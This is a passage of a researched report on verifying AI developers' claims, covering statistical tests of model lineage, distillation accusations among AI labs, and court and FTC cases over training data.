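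With so few problems, though, only a large difference would be convincing. If a model solves about 25% of each group, and there are 250 problems in one and 50 in the other, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points. Training that raised the score on the known problems by 10 points would therefore probably go unnoticed. OpenAI also receives the held-back questions whenever someone tests a model on them using its servers, and could then hire mathematicians to solve them.

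The promise also covers only training. A developer could keep it and still use the FrontierMath problems to choose between versions of a model, or to decide what kind of mathematical training data to buy for the next one. Both uses would raise the score without putting any of the problems into the training data, and no test for traces of the problems in the weights would detect either use.

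## Checking which earlier models a model was built from

A developer can also hide its use of another model by making false claims about its own model's lineage, such as "we trained this model from scratch" or "we used no other company's outputs". It may do so because a licence requires credit to the original developer, because a service's terms forbid training on its answers, or because it wants to show off its own chips or engineers and gains little from admitting that it started with a rival's work.

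### Copying, fine-tuning and distillation

Someone who copies a model publishes another developer's weights under a new name, perhaps after rounding the numbers to make the file smaller. Someone who fine-tunes a model starts from the other developer's weights and continues training. The changes can be drastic, as in "upcycling", where a developer copies the layers of an ordinary model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and trains the result further. Someone who distils a model needs only its answers, not its weights.

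| Undisclosed origin | What the developer took | Trace in the weights | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Finished weights | Almost every number matches | Identical answers, old names left in files |
| Fine-tuning | Starting weights | Strong resemblance to the parent, often even after long training | Copyright notices, the same rare knowledge |
| Distillation | Text | No link to the teacher's weights | Similar answers, the teacher's account logs, the training examples |

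A model can have more than one of these origins. In January 2025 DeepSeek released several small models made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama, the open models of Alibaba and Meta, on answers generated by its own model R1. DeepSeek disclosed both origins. If it hadn't, comparing weights could have revealed that the models were built from Qwen or Llama, but not that R1 was used.

### Comparing two sets of weights

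*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two sets of weights could have come from independent training runs. The null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the two sets are statistically independent. This holds whenever the runs started from separately drawn random numbers, even if both developers used the same data or one model learned from the other's answers. The test therefore counts a distilled model as independent of its teacher.

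The test relies on the arbitrary numbering of a neural network's hidden units, which calculate intermediate results. Each layer contains thousands of these units, and swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the model's outputs. There is therefore no reason to expect unit 500 in one model to resemble unit 500 in an independent model. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't renumber them, so unit 500 in a fine-tuned model usually still resembles unit 500 in its parent.

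For each layer, the program pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall. It then calculates how well the pairing follows the original numbering:

*r* = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*h*(*h*² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units and *d* is the difference between the numbers of two paired units. If every unit matches the unit with the same number, *r* is 1. For independent models, *r* should be close to 0. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 such units in each layer, so chance would rarely move *r* more than about 0.02 from 0. The program converts *r* into a p-value, the probability of a match at least this good if the models are independent, and combines the p-values from all the layers.

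Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs. The test identified all 69 related pairs. When Llama 2 was paired with each of four descendants, the p-values were below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, too small for the computer's usual number format. One descendant had trained on another 750 billion tokens, over a third as many as Llama 2 itself. When Llama 2 was paired with each of four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, consistent with chance.

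The test also confirmed a 2024 statement by Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, that the leaked model Miqu-70B was an old model Mistral had retrained from Llama 2. It found no sign that Writer's Palmyra-Fin-70B was built from Llama 2 70B (p = 0.54). But that result concerns only one possible parent, while "trained from scratch" means the model wasn't built from any earlier model, including those whose weights only their developers have.

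### Hiding a parent model

Anyone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units after fine-tuning, which doesn't change the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues designed a second version to deal with this. Many models calculate two quantities for each hidden unit and multiply them, so a shuffle that preserves the answers has to reorder both in the same way. The program pairs up the two models' units twice, once for each quantity, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version has no mathematical guarantee about false positives, but it behaved as a valid test should on the 141 unrelated pairs. It still detected a descendant of Llama 2 after the researchers replaced any one of its 32 layers with a wider one trained from scratch.

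Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start instead with the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. Their method can compare models with different sizes and vocabularies. They deleted all the embeddings of a small Qwen model and retrained it with another vocabulary. The relationship was undetectable after 1.6 billion tokens of training, but the evidence for it was overwhelming after 3.3 billion, once the new embeddings had adapted to the old layers. When they added random noise to two models' embeddings, the models' scores on a general-knowledge test fell almost to guessing level, but the match stayed above 99% of its maximum.

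These methods can also support a developer's account. Zhang and Goldstein found no significant link between the weights of DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which supports Moonshot's claim that it trained K2 itself. The finding is not evidence about whether Moonshot trained K2 on another model's answers.

In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) note that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main download site for open models, have no documented parent, and the site doesn't verify the parents that developers do name. Their tool reads a sample of a model's weights, usually 100–300 megabytes, and compares it with a database of known models. In its main test, it picked the right parent out of eight candidates for all 13 models, and it raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. If a model was made by averaging others, the tool can also estimate the proportions. It calculated 37%,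 35% and 29% for one model whose published proportions were 36%, 34% and 30%.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, even though its developers had made the model's 48 layers by copying and stacking layers from a 32-layer Mistral model. Zhang and Goldstein's method identified exactly which layers the developers had copied. If a developer may have restructured a model, finding no match with one test is therefore only weak evidence that the model wasn't built from an earlier one. Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that their tool works against someone determined to evade it.

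### Using the order of the training data

All these comparisons need both models' weights, but many companies offer their models only as an online service. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the order in which the original developer trained on its texts. Like a palimpsest, a parchment on which older writing shows through the new, a model keeps traces of earlier training texts, though it memorizes recent ones a little better. Models fine-tuned from it inherit this pattern.

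The original developer takes a random sample of its training texts and measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each one. It then checks whether the probabilities rise with the texts' position in the training order. Suitable comparison texts are hard to find for ordinary membership inference, but this test avoids the problem because the developer shuffled the data at random. An independent model may assign high probabilities to some of the texts, but those probabilities should not rise with the texts' position in the developer's shuffle.

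The correlation is typically only between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 tokens for descendants of Pythia and 5 million for descendants of OLMo. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three Pythia models with the weakest results had become much worse at predicting text than their parent, so developers who hid the relationship this way would have lost a good deal of quality. With more effort, a tester can also use the test on services that return only text, by estimating the probabilities from the answers.

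It also exposed an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that its developers described as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The model's predictions instead followed the order of the data in the ordinary Pile, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Researchers had been using this model to study how training works. Outsiders could find the mistake only because Pythia's developers had published the data and its order for both versions.

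The task is much harder if the original developer can't query the suspect model and has only text that it generated. One method counts phrases that the text shares with each part of the training data. For an unmodified Pythia model, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of text, 0.025 with 1.28 million and 0.0003 with 19.2 million. Another method repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, and checks whether the suspect text fits the original model better than the retrained ones. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, this gave a median p-value of 0.0014, though the results varied widely because it used only two retrained models. A short social media post doesn't contain enough text for the phrase count, and few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model.

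OpenAI could run such tests privately, but it would have to reveal some of its training data before anyone else could check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose just one part, such as the order in which it used Wikipedia articles.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model trained on its own Ascend chips, on 30 June 2025. Four days later a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), argues that Huawei upcycled the smaller model and then misrepresented Pangu's origin.

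Yoon and colleagues measured how widely the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices, the parts that relate each token to the others in a passage, which gave them four curves per model with one point per layer. The correlations between Pangu's curves and Qwen's were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927, while most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. They also showed that the curves stayed similar in a known case of upcycling, where Alibaba had turned one of its own small models into a mixture-of-experts model.

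Other evidence included the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the Chinese news site TMTPost. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) also summarises a former employee's claim that Huawei had reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab acknowledged using open-source code and said that it had followed the licences and marked the code properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Using open-source code would explain the copyright line, since a company can use Alibaba's software for running a model without using the model's weights, but it doesn't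 explain the curves.

The correlation of 0.927 is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It comes from comparing four curves with a few dozen points each, whereas the tests of Zhu and colleagues match thousands of units in every layer. Yoon and colleagues also report correlations as high as 0.9 between Qwen models of different sizes, which Alibaba probably trained separately. Similar training methods might therefore produce similar curves without shared weights. Their paper also has signs of haste, such as giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one place and 15 trillion in another.

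HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their comparison of 25 models and put it in a category of its own, "models of unclear origin". The accusation remains plausible but unproven. Pangu and Qwen are both available to download, so an independent laboratory could probably settle whether Pangu inherited Qwen's weights, unless Huawei disguised them unusually well.

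### Cursor and Kimi

Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, notes that prominent US developers were also releasing products based on Chinese open models while American companies accused Chinese ones of copying. The best-known case of an undisclosed base model involved Cursor, an American company that makes a popular coding tool.

Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026, and its announcement didn't mention that the company had started from another developer's weights. A user soon noticed a model name beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl" in data from Cursor's service, which suggested that Cursor had applied reinforcement learning to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The name alone wasn't proof, since an engineer could have typed it for other reasons, but Cursor then confirmed that Kimi was the base. One of its founders called the omission a mistake. Moonshot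 said that Cursor had used the model with permission, through a company that hosts AI models.

An accidental clue exposed the parent model, and statements from both companies confirmed it. Outsiders could not have tested the weights, because Cursor offered Composer 2 only as a service.

Cursor's Lee Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base. This is harder to check, because Moonshot knows only what went into the base and can't confirm Cursor's share. By the usual formula, pre-training the original Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and K2.5 had further training. If Robinson's fraction is right, Cursor must have added at least 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the total would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

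### Why outputs rarely prove distillation

DeepSeek-V3 sometimes told users that it was ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained it on OpenAI's answers, though many people thought it did. A model trained on ordinary web pages can learn to answer this way because the web is full of conversations in which an AI assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, and it may keep doing so unless later training teaches it another name. DeepSeek later gave the journal *Nature*'s referees a similar explanation for any OpenAI text in its data.

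The mistake is still slight evidence of distillation. Suppose 60% of models distilled from ChatGPT make it, as do 40% of models that only learned from the web. Someone who initially thought distillation 50% likely should raise their estimate to 60%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they probably change as more AI-written text appears online.

Similar style or mistakes are hardly more conclusive. Zhu and colleagues compared models' next-token probabilities and found that Llama 2 was closer to two independently trained models than to CodeLlama, which was built from Llama 2. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that independent models trained on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its fine-tuned version. Zhang and Goldstein cite evidence that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions.

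Outputs are more convincing evidence when they contain something a model could hardly have learned elsewhere. In 2024 the developers of MiniCPM, a Chinese model that reads images, suspected that another model, Llama3-V, was a copy. Zhang and Goldstein say the investigation used rare ancient Chinese inscriptions as questions and the modern characters as answers. Bin Adil and Aamir count Llama3-V among the proven cases of copying. Shared knowledge of this sort makes coincidence unlikely, but it can't always distinguish copied weights from distillation.

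A company that sells access to a model could create such evidence deliberately by watermarking the model's answers. The statistical watermark described earlier was detectable when it covered 5% of the training text. That is a large share for one publisher to supply, but one teacher's answers might make up most of a distilled model's fine-tuning set. The accused developer could still say that it bought the text from a data supplier or found it in a public dataset of chatbot conversations.

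### What account logs add

The teacher model's owner can use its logs to see when each account was opened, how it was paid for, where its traffic came from, and what questions were sent from it. Thousands of accounts with shared payment details and requests for detailed solutions to similar problems look very different from ordinary customers' accounts. The link to a rival is stronger still if its employees registered some of them.

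The competitor, not the developer, controls the logs, so they can test the developer's claim that it never used the competitor's model. They are much weaker support for the competitor's own accusation, since the competitor may want tighter export rules or fewer rivals. Outsiders normally see a summary at most. Publishing the full logs would expose customers' private conversations and help others avoid detection.

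Even complete logs show only that an account received some answers. The people behind it may have been testing the model, using it to write software, or reselling access. An investigator would also need the accused developer's training data to show that the answers were used in training. An auditor that both companies trust could search that data for the logged answers without showing either company the other's files. None of the accusations below led to a published comparison of this kind.

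### The accusations since January 2025

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that in late 2024 Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft published the records behind these claims. DeepSeek did not reply in detail until its exchange with *Nature*'s referees. In February 2026 OpenAI renewed the accusation in a memo to a US House committee, writing that people linked to DeepSeek had used intermediaries to disguise where their requests came from.

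The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the three companies from IP addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

*Rufus-Air*, the published recipe for fine-tuning, uses about 9 million examples. MiniMax's supposed exchanges would more than fill a training set of that size, Moonshot's would fill over a third of it, and DeepSeek's would fill less than 2%. A small set of good examples can still affect a model, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could also have come from testing a competitor's model or from programmers using it at work. Anthropic didn't publish the logs, so readers can't tell which explanation fits best.

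In July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to make Kimi K3. Researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). These innovations are a poor rebuttal, because a developer can invent a better architecture and still train it on another model's answers. The complaint about missing evidence was fair. The fingerprints that investigators later found in K3's weights concerned the chips, not the source of its training text.

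Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, alleging that Moonshot had used distillation on a wide scale. Four weeks later, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that both DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story about that report, identifies the resulting models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a few days later.

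DeepSeek released its model about six weeks after Astra came out, so it could have trained on Astra's answers. But pre-training V3 alone had taken longer than six weeks. If DeepSeek did use Astra's answers, it most likely did so in a late stage of training, such as fine-tuning, on a base model that already existed.

OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot had not commented on the report by the next day, according to a news item on the Thai site RYT9 (2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) says the allegations rest largely on anonymous sources and statements from American AI companies, with no public technical evidence to verify them. Repeated accusations from OpenAI and Anthropic make it more likely that some distillation took place, since the two competitors have separate logs and describe similar behaviour, but they don't show how much any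 particular model learned that way.

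## Training-data statements tested by courts and regulators

An American lawsuit can resolve questions that press accusations leave open, because a judge can order both sides to hand over their records. A developer chooses which questions to answer in a model card, how to word the answers and what evidence to show, but in a lawsuit an opponent trying to prove it wrong asks the questions, and a judge decides which ones it must answer.

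### How compulsory disclosure works

Most of the evidence comes out in discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand information from the other.

| Tool | What the other side gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | Emails, spreadsheets, code, lists of data | The developer's own lawyers do the searching |
| Written questions | Answers under oath | Lawyers draft the answers and object to broad questions |
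| Deposition | Spoken answers under oath, with follow-up questions | Witnesses can refuse to reveal legal advice |
| Inspection | Access to the training data, usually on a secured computer | The searchers must know what to look for |
| Subpoena | Records from outsiders, such as a cloud company or data seller | The outsider can ask a judge to narrow it |

Subpoenas can require evidence from the suppliers that Article 91 of the EU's AI Act does not cover. To protect trade secrets, the judge usually issues a protective order that lets only the lawyers and approved experts see confidential material.

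A false answer also carries more risk than a false model card. Lying under oath is a crime, and a judge can sanction a party that hides or destroys evidence, for example by making it pay the other side's legal costs or by treating a disputed fact as proved against it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by authors over the training of Meta's Llama models, the plaintiffs requested data that Meta had mentioned in its papers on Llama 2 and Llama 3. A judge at the US District Court for the Northern District of California thought this looked like "a staggering amount of data", and the plaintiffs narrowed their request. In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ordered Meta to provide two hours of sworn testimony about its measures to stop Llama reproducing copyrighted text. One witness had refused to say which prompts Meta had trained the model not to engage with. Chhabria ruled that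 legal privilege did not cover this information, because the question concerned what Meta did and not why.

### Advertising claims about training data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can demand documents and testimony before it brings a case. Two of its cases concern companies that described their training data in advertisements.

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software for products such as home security systems. From late 2018 to early 2024, its website advertised "zero gender or racial bias" thanks to training on "millions of faces". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Complaint* alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of those images with software. If so, IntelliVision overstated the number of people at least twentyfold.

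The website also mentioned training on "millions of images". The FTC did not include this statement in its charge about the training data, and it may have been true, since 20 images of each person would make two million. But software learns little about other people's faces from 20 versions of one face, and IntelliVision used the number to support a claim that its product worked equally well for everyone.

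The FTC could compare IntelliVision's accuracy claims with public tests by a US government laboratory, in which the company's software did not rank among the 100 best on one common measure of error. No public test could show how many faces the company had trained on, and the complaint does not explain the source of its figure of 100,000 faces. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims* (2025) reports that IntelliVision settled and that the FTC made the order final in January 2025. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp., Decision and Order*, the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so 100,000 is the agency's figure and not a court's finding. The order forbids false claims about accuracy, bias and the detection of fake faces, but does not expressly mention claims about the number of faces used in training.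 General consumer law still forbids false claims about that number.

Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98% accuracy and said it had trained the detector on "blog posts, Wikipedia, essays, and more". The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, alleged that Workado had not trained the model at all. Students in Norway had built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it on Hugging Face. They had trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

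The students had also published their test results. On non-academic text, the model's best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and it recognised AI-written text only 53.2% of the time. Anyone who knew which model Workado was using could have checked the advertisement against what the students had published, but customers didn't know because Workado had presented the training as its own work.

The FTC's only formal charge concerned the 98% accuracy figure, with the false description of the training data serving as background. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC, Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, requires the company to have good evidence for future claims about how well its detectors work and to email its customers about the settlement. The prescribed email explains the accuracy claim but doesn't mention the training data.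 Two advocacy groups had asked the FTC to require independent testing of the product, but the agency declined, saying the order already dealt adequately with the conduct in the complaint.

In both cases the training data mattered to the agency because the company had used it to promote the product's performance. The agency is much less likely to pursue a developer for misreporting a token count that buyers don't rely on.

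Journalists rather than a regulator found what Adobe had left out of its claims about training Firefly, its image generator. Adobe launched Firefly in March 2023 and promoted it as safe for commercial use because it had trained the model on its own Adobe Stock library, openly licensed material and works whose copyright had expired. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, a rival generator. Artists had sued Midjourney's developer for training on their work without permission.

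Contributors had uploaded the AI-generated images to Adobe Stock, so Adobe could still call them licensed. Adobe said they made up only 5% of Firefly's training data, and that it screened every image submitted to the library for trademarks, recognisable characters and artists' names. Screening may keep obvious copies out of the training data, but many customers had chosen Firefly to avoid relying on work taken without permission, and a person who types a prompt into Midjourney can't license the pictures Midjourney learned from. Adobe's original statement was therefore arguably true but narrower than those customers assumed. Adobe also did not publish the data that outsiders would need to check the 5% figure.

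### Anthropic and the pirated books

Copyright owners have more reason than most customers to pursue questions about training data, because they can win damages. But it is hard for them to start, because developers' public descriptions are seldom specific enough to be false.

Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024. Its model card, *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), describes the training data as a mixture of publicly available information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, data from labelling services and paid contractors, and data the company generated itself. The description doesn't mention books. In August 2024, Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, accusing it of copying their books.

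In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge William Alsup described what a lawsuit against Anthropic had uncovered. In early 2021 Ben Mann, one of the company's founders, downloaded the 196,640 books in Books3. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis (LibGen), a large pirate library. In July 2022 the company downloaded at least two million more from another, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Alsup wrote that Anthropic knew all three collections were pirated. In 2024 it began buying printed books instead, eventually millions, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages.

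The order is less clear about which books went into which models. Alsup cited evidence that Anthropic had trained models on at least two portions of LibGen and four of PiLiMi, but he did not name the models. Anthropic had given the authors' lawyers a spreadsheet showing the composition of various data mixes, then demanded it back in April 2025. The two sides were still arguing over it when Alsup ruled in June. Anthropic also objected that some of the authors' questions were too broad, and said it could not count all the copies it had made. Alsup held the gaps in the evidence against Anthropic because it had asked for a ruling in its favour before trial.

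The order came before trial, which affects how much weight a reader can put on it. At that stage, a judge relies on facts that the parties don't dispute and resolves doubts in favour of the side that did not ask for the ruling, here the authors. Alsup stated the downloads as fact, but said he was only assuming the authors' contention that each trained model contained compressed copies of their books.

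He ruled that fair use, an exception to copyright, covered training on the authors' books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not keeping pirated copies in a permanent library. Anthropic's remaining legal risk therefore came from how it had acquired the books, and it could owe a great deal of money for copies it had never used in training.

The parties settled in August 2025, a few months before trial. In July 2026 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a payment of $1.5 billion for 482,460 works, or about $3,000 each, in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). Several people have appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

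The approval order quotes a statement from Anthropic that no part of LibGen or PiLiMi was in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. This is compatible with Alsup's account if the models trained on those books were experimental ones. Press reports nevertheless differ on this point:

- The headline of the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as "used to train Claude".
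- Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* calls it unclear whether Anthropic trained on them at all.
- Courthouse News' *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* reports that Anthropic must certify that it did use the two collections in its commercial models, which is the opposite of the statement in the court's order and looks like a dropped "not".

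Anthropic's statement deserves more trust than a sentence in a model card because the authors' lawyers, who had seen far more of the evidence than the public has, accepted it as part of the agreement. Lieff Cabraser, one of their firms, repeats it without objection in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025). A provably false statement would also expose Anthropic to new claims. But the court was deciding whether the settlement was fair, and it made no finding about what was in the training data.

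The statement also covers only LibGen and PiLiMi, not Books3, and only commercial models, not experimental ones. It would still be literally true if an experimental model trained on pirated books had written text used to train a commercial one. Nothing in the court's orders suggests that Anthropic did this.

The lawsuit also revealed a source missing from the public descriptions. Alsup found that Anthropic had put scanned print books into the data for two models, which he again did not name. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows that in 2025 the company described the data for Claude 4 in almost the same words as for Claude 3, without mentioning print books, and received the transparency index's point for data acquisition. If Claude 4 was one of the two models, a reader would have to guess that "non-public data from third parties" included scanned used books. A notice about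 training data on Anthropic's website does list "physical texts" among the possible sources.

### What Meta's internal messages showed

Meta's public descriptions of its training data became vaguer. Its first Llama paper, published in February 2023, listed Books3 as a source. Five months later, the Llama 2 paper said only that the data came from publicly available sources and not from Meta's own products.

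The writers who sued in *Kadrey v. Meta* obtained a much fuller account. Meta had downloaded LibGen and Anna's Archive, a compilation of several pirate libraries, according to Mondaq's summary of the evidence. It had tried to license books from publishers but gave up because this was harder than it expected. The US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* reports that Meta trained several versions of Llama on the pirated books. Meta didn't contest that it had used the books, but argued that the use was lawful.

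Meta also asked to black out passages in court papers. *Told You Once Already* (2025) reproduces the order in which Chhabria rejected that request. He concluded that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity rather than protect business secrets from competitors. He quoted a Meta employee's warning that media coverage of the company using "a dataset we know to be pirated" could weaken its position in negotiations with regulators. The message is unusually good evidence because the employee wrote it for colleagues, not for a court or the public.

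Other claims from the same filings remain allegations. The plaintiffs said that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved the use of a pirated dataset. They also said that an employee had admitted removing copyright notices from LibGen, and they described the removal as an attempt to conceal infringement. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports both accusations.

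In June 2025 Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the authors' books was fair use. He relied partly on the authors' failure to present meaningful evidence that Llama had harmed the market for their books, according to the headnotes to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Within a week he also ruled for Meta on the removal of copyright notices, so he made no finding of concealment (Sookman, 2025). A separate claim about Meta's use of file-sharing networks to download the books was still pending after those rulings, according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*.

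Meta largely won the case, but the case provides the best evidence that it trained Llama on pirated books. Someone who looked only at the result might have wrongly concluded that it had not.

Even a good internal record of a download doesn't by itself show that the copy was used to train a particular model. The authors suing Meta argued that it had used its first download of LibGen, in October 2022, only to find out whether the books made good training data. Judge Chhabria considered this a reasonable first step towards training (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

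The records may also be incomplete. After the deadline for gathering facts, Meta told the court that it had set aside relevant documents and failed to hand them over, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order*. Chhabria asked both sides to propose further discovery to make up for this. The authors had been relying on Meta's lawyers to find and produce those documents.

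### The newspapers' search of OpenAI's data

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, and other newspapers followed. Their lawyers were allowed to search OpenAI's training data for the newspapers' articles, which no transparency index or model card makes possible. *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (The Verge Today, 2024) reports that the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching by November 2024, when they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of the evidence they had gathered. The loss was apparently an accident, but it meant that the lawyers depended on the company they were investigating to preserve their work.

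The parties then fought over other records. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein considered whether OpenAI had to reveal messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data. He thought privilege might protect them, but told the company that changing its position was "not a good look" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026)). In March, Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million records of ChatGPT's answers and parts of its president's journal, but postponed a decision on the plaintiffs' request for sanctions (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

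In July 2026 the newspapers filed a more serious motion for sanctions. They accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles, as MLex's *News outlets seek sanctions on OpenAI in US copyright litigation* (2026) reports. They alleged that OpenAI had run such searches before any of them sued. According to L'Orient Today, they also alleged that it had deleted billions of relevant ChatGPT conversations or made them unsearchable.

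The newspapers say they learned this only when OpenAI's corporate representative testified a second time under court order (Mealey's *Seeking Sanctions, Plaintiffs Say OpenAI Misled Them, Court On ChatGPT Searches* (2026)). If they are right, oral questioning produced an answer that two years of written requests had not. Outsiders can't easily check the newspapers' account, because The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the public version of the testimony is largely blacked out.

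These are one side's accusations, not findings. OpenAI did not immediately respond to journalists' questions about the motion. OpenAI defends training on published work as fair use on its page about the case, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. It also says that the plaintiffs' lawyers failed to reveal that they had funded a key study they were citing, and that the plaintiffs withdrew the study after the court granted OpenAI's motion.

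The newspapers asked the court to award their legal fees and to formally find that the chat records show OpenAI misused their work. If the court made that finding to punish OpenAI for missing evidence, it would be treating the misuse as proved without having examined that evidence. The ruling would show that OpenAI had behaved badly in the lawsuit, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the company used the articles.

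### Delay, cost and sealed evidence

Developers release models much faster than courts decide cases, so by the time a court or agency establishes what went into a model, most customers may have moved on to its successors. The authors sued Anthropic in August 2024, and the court approved the settlement 23 months later. The newspapers and OpenAI were still filing motions in the autumn of 2026, almost three years after the *Times* sued. IntelliVision had advertised for about five years that its software was trained on "millions of faces" before the FTC acted.

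Few people could afford to check a claim this way on their own. The authors' lawyers in the Anthropic case had worked about 22,500 hours and spent almost $3 million on expenses by December 2025, according to the approval order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Lawyers will take that risk without upfront payment only if the possible damages are very large. An author who finds one essay in a dataset, or a researcher who doubts a compute figure, has little to offer them. Extracted passages may help an author show that a case is worth bringing, but the case still needs funding.

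The parties to a lawsuit also investigate only what could affect the result. Anthropic downloaded over seven million copies of books, but the settlement covers 482,460 works. Many of the copies were duplicates, and the settlement excluded books that lacked a timely US copyright registration or had neither an ISBN nor Amazon's equivalent. Nobody in the case needed to establish how many tokens Claude trained on, how much compute it used or what the reinforcement learning rewarded, so a false claim about any of these could have gone undetected.

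More specific public statements, such as those that California's AB 2013 requires, would give opponents more to test. A plaintiff who obtained a developer's internal records could compare them line by line with its published statements.

Even then, the public might not see the comparison. Some filings in the Anthropic case stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, less than three weeks before authors' deadline to opt out of the settlement. Martínez-Olguín ruled that this was fair because the court's main decisions were already public. The authors' lawyers and experts know more than any other outsiders about what Anthropic trained on, but the protective order remains enforceable after the settlement, so they can't publish the confidential records they saw.

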